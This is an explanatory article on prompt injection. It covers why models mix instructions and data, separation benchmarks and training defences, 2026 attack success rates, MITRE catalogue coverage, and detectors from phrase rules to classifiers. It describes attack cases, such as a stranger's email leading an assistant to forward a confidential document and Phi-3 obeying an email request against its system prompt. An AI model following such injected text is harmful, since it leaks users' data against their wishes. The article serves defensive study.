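That cure is the parameterised query. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. An unsafe program inserts whatever the visitor typed into a database command. The database can't tell which characters the programmer wrote, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can change what the whole command does. A safe program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then works out what the command does from the programmer's text alone. If the visitor types a valid instruction to delete every record, the database searches for a customer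 with that name and finds none.

A language model has no step at which the commands are fixed and everything later counts as data. It computes each new token from the whole sequence, so any part of that sequence may affect what it does. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve the application. The developer has no placeholder for the CV that would ensure the system treats this sentence only as text to score.

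David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix it in a language model, and advises developers to limit what the model can do and to avoid using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

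Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to another old problem, the buffer overflow. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and for decades attackers could send data that the machine ran as a program. Processor makers eventually added a setting that marks areas of memory as not executable, but defenders also needed other protections and safer programming languages. In both comparisons, the older systems became much safer once something outside the attacker's control enforced the separation between instructions and data.

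David C is right that today's models have nothing like this, but the claim that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions "under the hood" goes too far. To predict the next token well, a model must be somewhat sensitive to who is speaking, because the text that follows a user's request usually differs from the text that follows a quoted email, and a model can learn that difference. David C's own article lists training models to prioritize instructions, and marking data as data, among the ways to make attacks harder.

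### The same words from two people

The lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data creates a problem for detection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to end its summary with a recipe for lemon cake, and the next day a stranger's email contains the same sentence. The email is an injection, but a detector that receives only the sentence must give the same verdict both times. It will either flag the user's legitimate request or miss the injection.

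A better detector wouldn't help, because its input lacks the information it would need. If users and attackers write a given sentence equally often, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the creation of a scheduled task with no other context.

Few sentences are quite so evenly shared, and Pant and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show how the error depends on the overlap. Suppose half of the items are trusted and half are untrusted. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve in telling them apart is

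$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two groups are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. At 0 the best possible method is wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. At 0.9 it is wrong 5% of the time, and at 0.998 only 0.1% of the time. An error of zero requires that nothing in one group could also occur in the other. Single words clearly fail this condition, because developers and strangers both write "the", "you" and "should".

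Pant and colleagues also argue that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. Their theorem is about a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if two versions of an untrusted text that mean the same thing, such as a plain one and an encoded one, always lead to the same decisions about refusing, using tools and saving memories. This is not the same as resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every instruction in untrusted text, encoded or not, would also have this property. However, an attacker can exploit a model that lacks it.

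The theorem is also about guarantees, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. It is equally consistent with a model that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails half the time. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who promises complete protection from inside the model.

### What the markers add

A detector can use the text around a sentence as well as the sentence itself. The user's lemon cake request comes after a marker for the user's turn, while the stranger's comes after a marker for a tool result, a sender's address and some text about a delivery. A detector that receives the whole context window therefore gets a different input in each case and can classify the two requests differently.

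The identical-text argument therefore rules out perfect detection only for detectors whose only input is the text. This limit matters because many filters check one passage at a time, but it does not mean that prompt injection is undetectable in general.

The markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and they affect the model only through what it learned in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls role labels and similar devices useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. The difficulty, according to the survey, is making them "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". Pant and colleagues add that text markers can be forged. Software can stop the crudest forgeries by removing the reserved sequences from outside text before joining it to the rest, but an outsider can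 still write an email laid out like a message from the developer.

Markers can also be wrong or too coarse. If the user pastes the stranger's email into the chat, the whole message gets the user's marker. That marker correctly records who sent the message but doesn't show which part the stranger wrote. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) is about this situation, and its subtitle uses the term "unmarked prompt seam" for the boundary between the pasted text and the user's own words.

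A harder case is that a model can follow instructions in data even when every marker is correct. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) had Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, summarise emails. One email, from a colleague, was about a team-building event and asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The system prompt prohibited acting on requests in emails, but the model called the function for sending mail anyway.

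Daniel did nothing wrong. His request was for the person reading the email, and the model wrongly treated it as a request to itself. But a stranger could send the same message, with the same marker in the same position, to test whether an assistant obeys incoming mail, and the two emails would differ only in the sender's purpose.

The model should summarise the request and send nothing in both cases, so controlling it doesn't require knowing what the sender intended. Detecting an attack does require knowing the sender's intent, at least if an alert is supposed to mean more than "this email contains a request". ATT&CK has the same difficulty with ambiguous techniques, where an intruder and a support technician type the same command. Here too, the solution is likely to be evidence from outside the event.

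### Measuring how well a model separates the two

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure separation that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. They put the same harmless instruction, which they call a probe, first among the model's instructions and then in its data, and compare the results. Their separation score is

$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[D\big(g(s, x+d),\; g(s+x, d)\big)\big]$$

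where *g* is the model, *s* the task, *d* the data and *x* the probe. *D* is a measure of how much two sets of possible outputs differ, and the 𝔼 means an average over many examples. A program that simply ran its two inputs together, with nothing to show where one ended, would produce the same output both times and score 0.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead chose probes with a one-word answer, which they call a witness, that is very unlikely to appear by accident. In one example, the task is to judge whether a comment about a company's product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the probe.

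The practical score counts only the probes whose witness appears when they are placed among the instructions. It is the share of those probes whose witness does not appear when they are placed in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes as instructions, and still answers 20 of those 80 as data, its separation score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The share of probes it answers as instructions, here 80%, is a second measure called utility. Without it, a model too weak to answer any probes might look safe.

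The SEP dataset has 9,160 examples built from 30 kinds of task and 100 probes. The nine models tested on it are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date.

| Model | Separation, no defence | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no defence | Utility, best prompt | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | 96.6% | – |
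| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | 83.2% | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

"Best prompt" means that the researchers told the model which part was data and chose the wording that worked best on a separate set of examples. Fine-tuning means further training, here on pairs of outputs in which one responded to a probe and the other didn't. It produced excellent separation but made the models much worse at following instructions they were supposed to follow. GPT-4 did very well with a good prompt, but judging by its scores, it still answered a little over 400 probes that it should have treated as data.

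Two features of the experiment make the figures hard to interpret. In the condition with no defence, the system prompt served as the instructions and the user's message as the data, but developers train chat models to do what users ask. Some of the low scores in the first column therefore reflect models behaving as trained. GPT-4 also helped write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

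More capable models often did worse. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 without a defence, and Gemma-7B scored below Gemma-2B. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models complete both tasks, while weaker ones manage only the main one. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), a benchmark, tests the same kind of harmless distraction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and leftover system messages inside a document. Its subtitle reports an "inverse scaling law", meaning that robustness falls as models get larger.

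The probe has the same wording in both places, so a model that treated text the same wherever it came from would score close to 0. Every model scored well above that. These older models were bad at separating instructions from data, but their behaviour already depended on which part of the input an instruction was in.

### Training models to respect the markers

Researchers have tried to make models give the markers more weight. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks kinds of input by priority, with pure data last. They fine-tuned a model to follow this ranking when instructions conflict.

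StruQ, by Chen and colleagues in the same year, uses specific tokens to enclose the real instructions and fine-tunes models to follow only instructions inside that block. SecAlign, a 2025 paper that shares two authors with StruQ, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer does the original task, and the worse one obeys the injected instruction.

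In all three methods, the model learns from examples to separate instructions from data, so the separation may fail if an attacker finds a situation unlike those examples.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also changes the model's input. It gives every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data embedding is the ordinary embedding split into pairs of numbers, with each pair rotated by 90 degrees, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The application chooses which embedding to use based on where the text came from, so a stranger who sends an email can't turn the rotation off, whatever the email says.

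The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions of the same models with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points with little change in usefulness, and made indirect injections less successful on average.

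| Collection of indirect attacks | Success against standard models | Success against ASIDE models |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. Almost all of the improvement in the last row comes from two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE. Against direct injections, ASIDE helped on two of the four tests, barely helped on a third and made no difference on the fourth.

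In the paper's most informative test, a simple classifier was trained to decide from a model's internal values whether each token was an instruction or data. For ASIDE models, the classifier was right every time from the first layer. For standard models, it became reliable only after several layers, which means that these models work out a token's role from its surroundings.

The ASIDE results bear on the theorem of Pant and colleagues, who prove that trusted and untrusted text overlap for single words but assume it for the deeper layers. They defend the assumption by arguing that a model with completely separate representations couldn't process both kinds of text together. ASIDE models come close to being a counterexample, since the classifier separated the two kinds perfectly at first and the models still worked. But a perfect score on test prompts doesn't rule out overlap, especially for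 text an attacker has designed to cause it.

ASIDE models had unmistakable information about which tokens were data, but they still followed more than a quarter of the injections in StruQ-ID. In another experiment, the researchers gave an injected instruction the embeddings meant for real instructions and changed nothing else. The model then followed it almost twice as often. The label therefore had a strong influence on the model but did not reliably prevent it from following injected instructions.

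*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026) wraps each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block with its own identifier. The model learns to act only when a separate command names both the instruction to carry out and the data to use. Some training examples include up to three competing instructions and irrelevant data. This format is closer to a parameterised query than a plain role marker is, but the model still learns the rule through training, and all the blocks pass through the same attention.

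### How well current models resist injection

The largest AI companies now train their models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find successful attacks, so that OpenAI could train other models to resist them. OpenAI has stopped using two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

The figures below come from tests during 2026. An attack succeeds if the model does what the injected text asks.

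| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, first attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 129 web-browsing scenarios | 0% |
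| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 4.20% |

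The Opus 4.6 results are from a VentureBeat article on the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The Opus 5 results are from The Decoder, an AI news site. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both figures for Astra and the Gray Swan figure for Sol. The October results are from a Chinese-language news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

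Direct attacks have become very hard. Astra resisted 99.99% of OpenAI's attempts to make it violate the instruction hierarchy. Indirect attacks still succeed more often, and they matter most for the email assistant.

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra measure different things. The 0.21% figure is an average success rate from OpenAI's test, which uses the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI used in training. The 8.5% figure uses 1,810 selected attacks that Gray Swan, an outside security company, supplied, and it counts a scenario as a failure for the model if any of 15 attempts worked. The 8.5% figure matters more if an attacker can send 15 emails. Comparing models from different companies is less reliable than comparing models from one company, because the attacks and safeguards may differ.

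In more than a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. This suggests that the number of attempts matters less in some scenarios than in others. The model was probably very resistant in some and quite weak in others, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular application.

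Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 browsing scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be up to about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what it will encounter. They were not random, and real attackers will look for scenarios the testers didn't include. As TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's figures, success rates in a test are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

The models can also produce false positives. According to 鲍, OpenAI has observed that its newer models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections. A parameterised query avoids this error because the database treats a customer's name as data, whether or not it looks like an attack.

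### Where this leaves the idea of one stream

Models receive instructions and data as a single sequence, and in standard designs every part of it goes through the same embeddings and attention. But "undifferentiated" is the wrong word for it, because models from 2024 already responded differently to the same words in different places. In tests, today's models read web pages and emails full of hostile instructions, ignore nearly all of them, and still do what their users ask. Some of that success may come from recognising malicious content, since the attacks often involve theft or damage. That is very unlikely to explain all of it, because developers also explicitly train the models to rank instructions by who gave them.

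The ranking is still learned, however, and can fail without leaving a log entry. When Windows creates a scheduled task, the code that creates the task also records it. A model performs the same kind of calculation whether it takes an instruction from an email or from the user, and its only output is the next token. Its internal values might contain a usable trace, but that is a separate question. The application does have a reliable record of who wrote each text until it joins the texts together, and its developer can choose to keep that record.

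## What do MITRE's catalogues say about detecting prompt injection?

Prompt injection appears in three MITRE catalogues. In ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems, MITRE recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. D3FEND, which covers defences, does not yet list the objects an injection affects. MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK in October 2026 without adding a new category of log for it, so any log MITRE recommends there for detecting it must belong to an existing category.

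### ATLAS and its logging advice

In ATLAS, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, and its direct, indirect and triggered forms are sub-techniques AML.T0051.000, .001 and .002. MITRE's definition of the indirect form includes injected "text or multimedia", so a log that keeps only text would miss an instruction inside an image. MITRE says the attacker may also hide the injection from the user, who may then have nothing to report. The effects can last for a whole session with the model, according to MITRE, so an investigator tracing one strange answer may have to go back to the start of the conversation.

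MITRE's *Direct* form is easier to investigate in one respect, because the attacker is a user of the model. If the application records which account sent each message, investigators can find the attacker's account in the log. In an indirect injection, the log records the victim's account instead.

An injection is often one step in a longer attack, and ATLAS has entries for some of the other steps. In October 2025, MITRE added the triggered form of prompt injection, along with entries for finding out which tools an agent has and for stealing data through an agent's tool calls. The entry *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers an earlier step, in which the attacker puts malicious content where an agent's tools will retrieve it.

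Suppose a stranger's email gets the email assistant to forward a confidential document. For each step, the table below lists the ATLAS entry and the records that such an assistant might leave.

| Step | ATLAS entry | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives in the mailbox | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | The mail server's delivery log |
| The model follows the email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | No separate event, though the email is part of the model's input |
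| The model asks to send a message | AI Agent Tool Invocation | The application's log of tool calls, if it has one |
| The document leaves the company | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The mail server's log of sent messages |

In three of the four steps, ordinary software performs a specific action that it can log. The remaining step, the injection itself, produces no separate event for the surrounding software to log.

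MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for version 2026.07, stores each technique as a record with a name, a description, dates, a maturity rating and the kinds of system it applies to. The ratings include "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized", and the kinds of system include "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". The record has no field for detection advice or logs. On its own, this is weak evidence that ATLAS lacks such advice, because ATT&CK also keeps its detection links outside the technique record.

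Some ATLAS records refer to a matching ATT&CK technique, so a defender could follow the reference to the ATT&CK page and use the detection strategy there. But ATLAS version 2026.07 is older than ATT&CK's prompt injection entries, so it can't refer to them.

ATLAS's advice on record-keeping is in a mitigation called AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024). It recommends that organisations log the inputs and outputs of the AI models they run and monitor those logs for threats. The advice is oddly placed, since mitigations normally stop an attack or limit its damage, and logging does neither until someone reads the log. It is also much less specific than the detection advice for a Windows scheduled task, because it names no event number or field to search.

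The advice is still good. An investigator who already suspected the lemon cake email could use a full log of inputs and outputs to find the stranger's sentence in the model's input and the recipe in its output, which would be strong evidence.

Whether a log of inputs reveals the injection depends on what the developer counts as an input. The user typed only a request to summarise the newest email, so a log of what users type would contain nothing suspicious. The log has to include the whole context window as the software assembled it. It would then also contain every other email the assistant had read, which would make it expensive to store and a tempting target for thieves.

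A full log also passes two of the three tests for a separable data source. The record exists if the developer keeps it, and the attacker can't avoid appearing in it, because text that never enters the context window can't influence the model. The log fails the remaining test because harmless emails enter the context window in the same way. A log entry alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the bare fact that someone created a scheduled task. To learn more, an analyst has to examine the logged text.

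### D3FEND's empty entries

In D3FEND, an artifact is a digital object that an attack affects. MITRE uses artifacts to infer which defences apply. If an attack creates a file, for instance, the relevant defences include those that inspect files.

D3FEND includes the ATLAS techniques, but it has no such links for prompt injection. In August 2026, its pages for direct and indirect injection listed no artifacts. In late October, both still had a notice that none were "defined on this offensive technique (yet)" and an invitation to contribute some.

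The page for AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning has the same notice, although MITRE defines that technique partly as placing documents where an agent's tools will find them, and a document is an ordinary digital object. The notice therefore doesn't show that prompt injection affects no identifiable object. The most likely explanation is that nobody has identified the affected objects for these entries. D3FEND's entry for social engineering is also empty.

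Filling in the prompt injection pages would be harder, though. The stranger's email is an object, but so is every other email, and the attack changes the model's behaviour without altering any of them. The context window might be a better choice, although it isn't a file or a process. The application assembles it for one request and may discard it afterwards. D3FEND could define it as an artifact and link it to defences that inspect a model's input. That would tell defenders where to look, but they would still need a way to recognise an injection.

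### What changed in ATT&CK version 20

MITRE describes the October 2026 additions as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. The distinction matters for prompt injection, which targets the AI system, because much of ATT&CK's AI material is about attackers who use AI as a tool. For example, the same release added a campaign in which intruders used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems.

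*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese press report by 三村 (2026), lists prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents among the new techniques in ATT&CK v20. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams by Rees, lists Indirect Prompt Injection as T1698 and Direct Prompt Injection as T1699.

Both are full techniques in ATT&CK but sub-techniques of a single entry in ATLAS. ATT&CK has no separate entry for triggered injection, so an analyst would probably file most cases under T1698.

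Rees lists both under the Execution tactic, where ATT&CK also puts scheduled tasks. In ATLAS, MITRE describes execution techniques as ones that result in "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system". Prompt injection fits this description only loosely. An intruder's scheduled task starts a new Windows process, which Sysmon can record. The assistant is already running when it reads the lemon cake email, and it carries on as usual without starting a new program.

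Giving prompt injection its own technique numbers is an improvement, because before version 20 analysts had to describe it using techniques meant for other attacks. Tech Jacks Solutions, which runs a cybersecurity news service, matched one form of indirect injection against AI agents to four existing ATT&CK techniques and rated it hard to detect. Phishing is an obvious candidate for such a list, but it fits only partly because it covers just the delivery of a deceptive message, and that message is meant to deceive a person. Shared numbers also make incidents easier to count, which would help with the mismatch between the views of OWASP's practitioners and its incident record.

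The table compares the company-network part of ATT&CK in the April and October releases, using totals from MITRE's notes for versions 19 and 20.

| | Version 19, April 2026 | Version 20, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 222 | 227 | +5 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 | +4 |
| Detection strategies | 697 | 703 | +6 |
| Analytics | 1,758 | 1,770 | +12 |
| Data components | 106 | 106 | 0 |
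| Mitigations | 44 | 44 | 0 |

In April, there were as many detection strategies as techniques and sub-techniques combined, so the three entries that now seem to lack a strategy are probably among the newest. The totals don't show whether either form of prompt injection is among those three.

Every log reference in an ATT&CK analytic must name a data component, and the release notes list no new components for this part of ATT&CK. Any log that MITRE recommends for T1698, T1699 or the new entry on taking data out through AI agents must therefore belong to one of the existing 106 components.

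### What the existing components can record

The component revisions in version 20 are little evidence that MITRE had prompt injection in mind. Thirteen components received a new minor version number, including Application Log Content, where records from an email assistant would naturally go. But ATT&CK's three parts share many components, and work on industrial control systems and mobile phones could account for all 13 revisions. Twelve of the components received the same revision in the part on industrial control systems, where the number of analytics rose from 96 to 302. The other, Host Status, received it in the part on mobile phones.

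A better approach is to list what each of these components could record. The next table does this for the stranger's email that gets the assistant to forward a confidential document.

| Data component | What it could record | Part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Application Log Content | The email's delivery, the model's input and the tool call, if the applications log them | All of it |
| Network Traffic Content | The text sent to the model's provider, if the company can decrypt the traffic | The injected text |
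| Network Traffic Flow | How much data left and where it went | Consequence |
| File Access | The agent opening the confidential document | Consequence |
| Process Creation and Command Execution | Nothing here, but useful if an agent can run programs | Consequence |
| Logon Session Creation | A later login with a password found in the document | Consequence |

Most of these components record the consequences of an injection. Two could capture the injected text, but only as part of a much longer text. None has an event for the moment when the model takes an instruction from the wrong source. In contrast, the name of the Scheduled Job Creation component almost describes the scheduled-task technique.

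Application Log Content looks the most promising because it covers the most, but this breadth is also a weakness. MITRE's *Application Log Content* (2021), last revised on the day version 20 came out, includes logs from websites, email systems, online services, cloud platforms and general monitoring software. It says email logs contain "metadata about emails sent, received, or blocked", such as addresses and message identifiers. A log of that kind wouldn't contain the sentence about lemon cake, which is in the body of the email.

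An older version of the component gives a more detailed picture. Y-Security's *DC0038 Application Log Content* (2021), a copy of version 2.0, includes these channels for incoming mail, among others:

| What the mail log should reveal | Does the lemon cake email match? |
|---|---|
| Odd headers, or failed checks on whether the sender's address is genuine | No, the stranger uses their own address |
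| Links from suspicious sources | No, it contains no links |
| Attachments with suspicious details | No, it has no attachments |
| A "From" line that doesn't match the account that sent the email | No, they match |
| A burst of messages to one recipient | No, it is a single email |

These are sensible ways to look for phishing and similar abuse, but the lemon cake email avoids them all without its sender trying to hide. An injection only needs the assistant to read a sentence, whereas a phishing email normally has to get the victim to visit a website, open a file or trust a false name, any of which can leave a trace in the mail log.

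The same list includes a log called "Application Log" whose channel is "None". An analytic for prompt injection could cite a log like this and satisfy ATT&CK's rules, but the defender would still have to work out which application, entry and field to search.

Each ATT&CK analytic covers one platform, and the platforms listed on Rees's page for version 20 include Windows, Linux, office software and online services, but not language models or agents. MITRE would therefore have to file an analytic for the email assistant under office software or online services, and one for a coding agent on a laptop under the laptop's operating system. This works fairly well for the coding agent, because its commands start processes that the operating system can record. But if an assistant runs entirely on a supplier's servers, the defender has only the logs the supplier chooses to provide.

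### Did ATT&CK absorb prompt injection or just file it?

An optimist could see the unchanged total of 106 as good news, because ATT&CK's components are meant to be general. MITRE can add a log of model inputs as a new source under Application Log Content without changing the overall structure, just as it can add a new Windows event under Process Creation. On this view, prompt injection is one more technique that leaves traces across mail logs, application logs and network records, which an analytic can combine. MITRE had already done much the same for social engineering in April, with analytics that connect a message to the unusual action that follows it.

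A pessimist would answer that Application Log Content is so broad that almost anything fits in it. The category can hold a mail server's delivery record, a request to a container system or a phone call record, so putting prompt injection there shows only that an application was involved. ATT&CK's link between technique and record wouldn't help a defender find anything that distinguishes the attack from ordinary email.

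The unchanged total of 106 components is weak evidence for either view, because MITRE evidently adds techniques routinely without adding components. Its notes for version 19, which added social engineering, also list no new components for company networks. MITRE would probably have kept the total at 106 whether prompt injection fitted the existing records well or badly.

The optimistic view is convincing for data theft through agents, because mail logs and network records capture the technique's defining act, which is data leaving. These records may not show that an agent was responsible, or why it acted. But an analyst can still check whether the recipient is new, whether the document is confidential and whether the user was active at the time, as they would for data theft by any other method.

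The pessimistic view is closer to the truth for the injection itself. The records that ATT&CK already had can show that a stranger's email arrived and that an agent later did something unusual. They can't show that the email caused the action unless the application also kept the model's input, and even then someone has to judge which of the many sentences in that input the model followed. By contrast, Windows event 4698 records the creation of a scheduled task and the account responsible in a single entry.

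MITRE could narrow the gap without changing ATT&CK's structure by adding two log sources. One would record a language model's complete input and the origin of each passage, and the other would record tool calls. An analytic could then look for a tool call soon after text from a new outside sender entered the context window, much as the scheduled-task analytic looks for a program starting soon after someone creates a task. But application developers would have to produce those logs in a consistent form, and no single company standardizes them as Microsoft does for Windows events.

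An analytic like that could detect the theft of the document, but it would miss the original lemon cake email. The assistant has to read that email to do its job, and it responds only by adding a recipe to the summary. It makes no unusual tool call and no data leaves the company, so the only evidence is in the text.

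## Can prompt injection be detected in the text the model reads?

Detectors can recognise many prompt injections from the text alone, but their accuracy varies widely between kinds of text. If injections are rare, even good detectors would raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the email assistant's developer logs the whole context window and runs a detector on each document before the model reads it. The detector then has to flag the lemon cake email or let it through.

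The main methods are to match known phrases, to train a classifier on examples, and to use a second language model.

### Matching known phrases

Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, has published a rule of the first kind called *MCP Prompt Injection*. It applies to logs of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. These logs record the messages between an AI assistant and its tools, including at least a preview of what the tools return.

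The rule selects incoming messages that contain any of seven fixed phrases. Most of these either tell a model to ignore its instructions or imitate a message from the system. The rule extracts the suspicious text, along with any file path or database query in the message. It groups the matches by machine and source, counts them, and records when the first and last occurred. Splunk runs the search every hour by default, and each result becomes a finding for an analyst, with a risk score of 50.

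Splunk lists several harmless causes of a match. Security staff may be testing their own defences, or a programmer may be building a detector. The assistant may be reading training material about prompt injection, or a user may be quoting an attack they saw elsewhere. Text unrelated to prompt injection could also match, because one of the seven phrases is "new directive", which could easily appear in an email about European Union law. Splunk supplies the rule switched off, with an empty filter where each organisation can add its own exclusions.

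Splunk gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The rule passes the company's automated tests, which show only that it works on sample data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a similar set of keyword rules on 3,918 prompts, a little over half of them injections. The rules caught 3.5% of the injections and flagged none of the harmless prompts. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects, they flagged 22.9%, more than six times the rate at which they caught injections.

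*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result for attacks. A first filter, which looked for known signatures and structural oddities, caught three of 20 injection attempts inside security logs.

Phrase rules still need few resources, and an analyst can see at once why one matched. If a delivery notice from a stranger contains an explicit command to override the system prompt, someone should look at it. The lemon cake email contains no such command, so Splunk's rule would not match it.

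### Training a classifier

A trained classifier works without a list of phrases. Its developer collects texts labelled as injections or as harmless and trains a small language model to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through.

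The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained caught 98.4% of injections in prompts like those in its training data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections.

A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because in one training run the classifier gave a score of at least 0.9 to 32.1% of the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts. A simpler classifier, which Shire and Kim could inspect word by word, gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help preventing prompt injection. The user wanted to make a legal research tool resistant to hijacking.

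Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The classifier seems to have learned what the new examples looked like without learning much about harmless security questions in general.

Words typical of injections can also make general safety filters flag harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several filters on harmless prompts containing these words. One filter, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while others flagged none.

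### Classifiers inside an agent

The email assistant's classifier would mostly read emails and tool results, which look quite different from prompts that people type. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors on tool results from two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and with no attacker present, so everything the tools returned was harmless.

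Liu then planted AgentDojo's ready-made attacks and ran the same calls again. Any result that changed contained injected text. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added some from a third collection to the names of products in a simulated shop. The study also included BIPIA, an older collection that puts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's standard threshold. The other columns show the share of injections each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in that collection.

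| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
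| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. At its standard threshold it caught roughly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flagged a large share of the harmless results. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to one of these harmless results, a banking tool's message confirming a password update.

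These false alarms add up over a task. An AgentDojo task involves three or four tool results on average. If the software stopped the agent whenever PIGuard flagged one, it would interrupt about 60% of tasks in which nothing was wrong.

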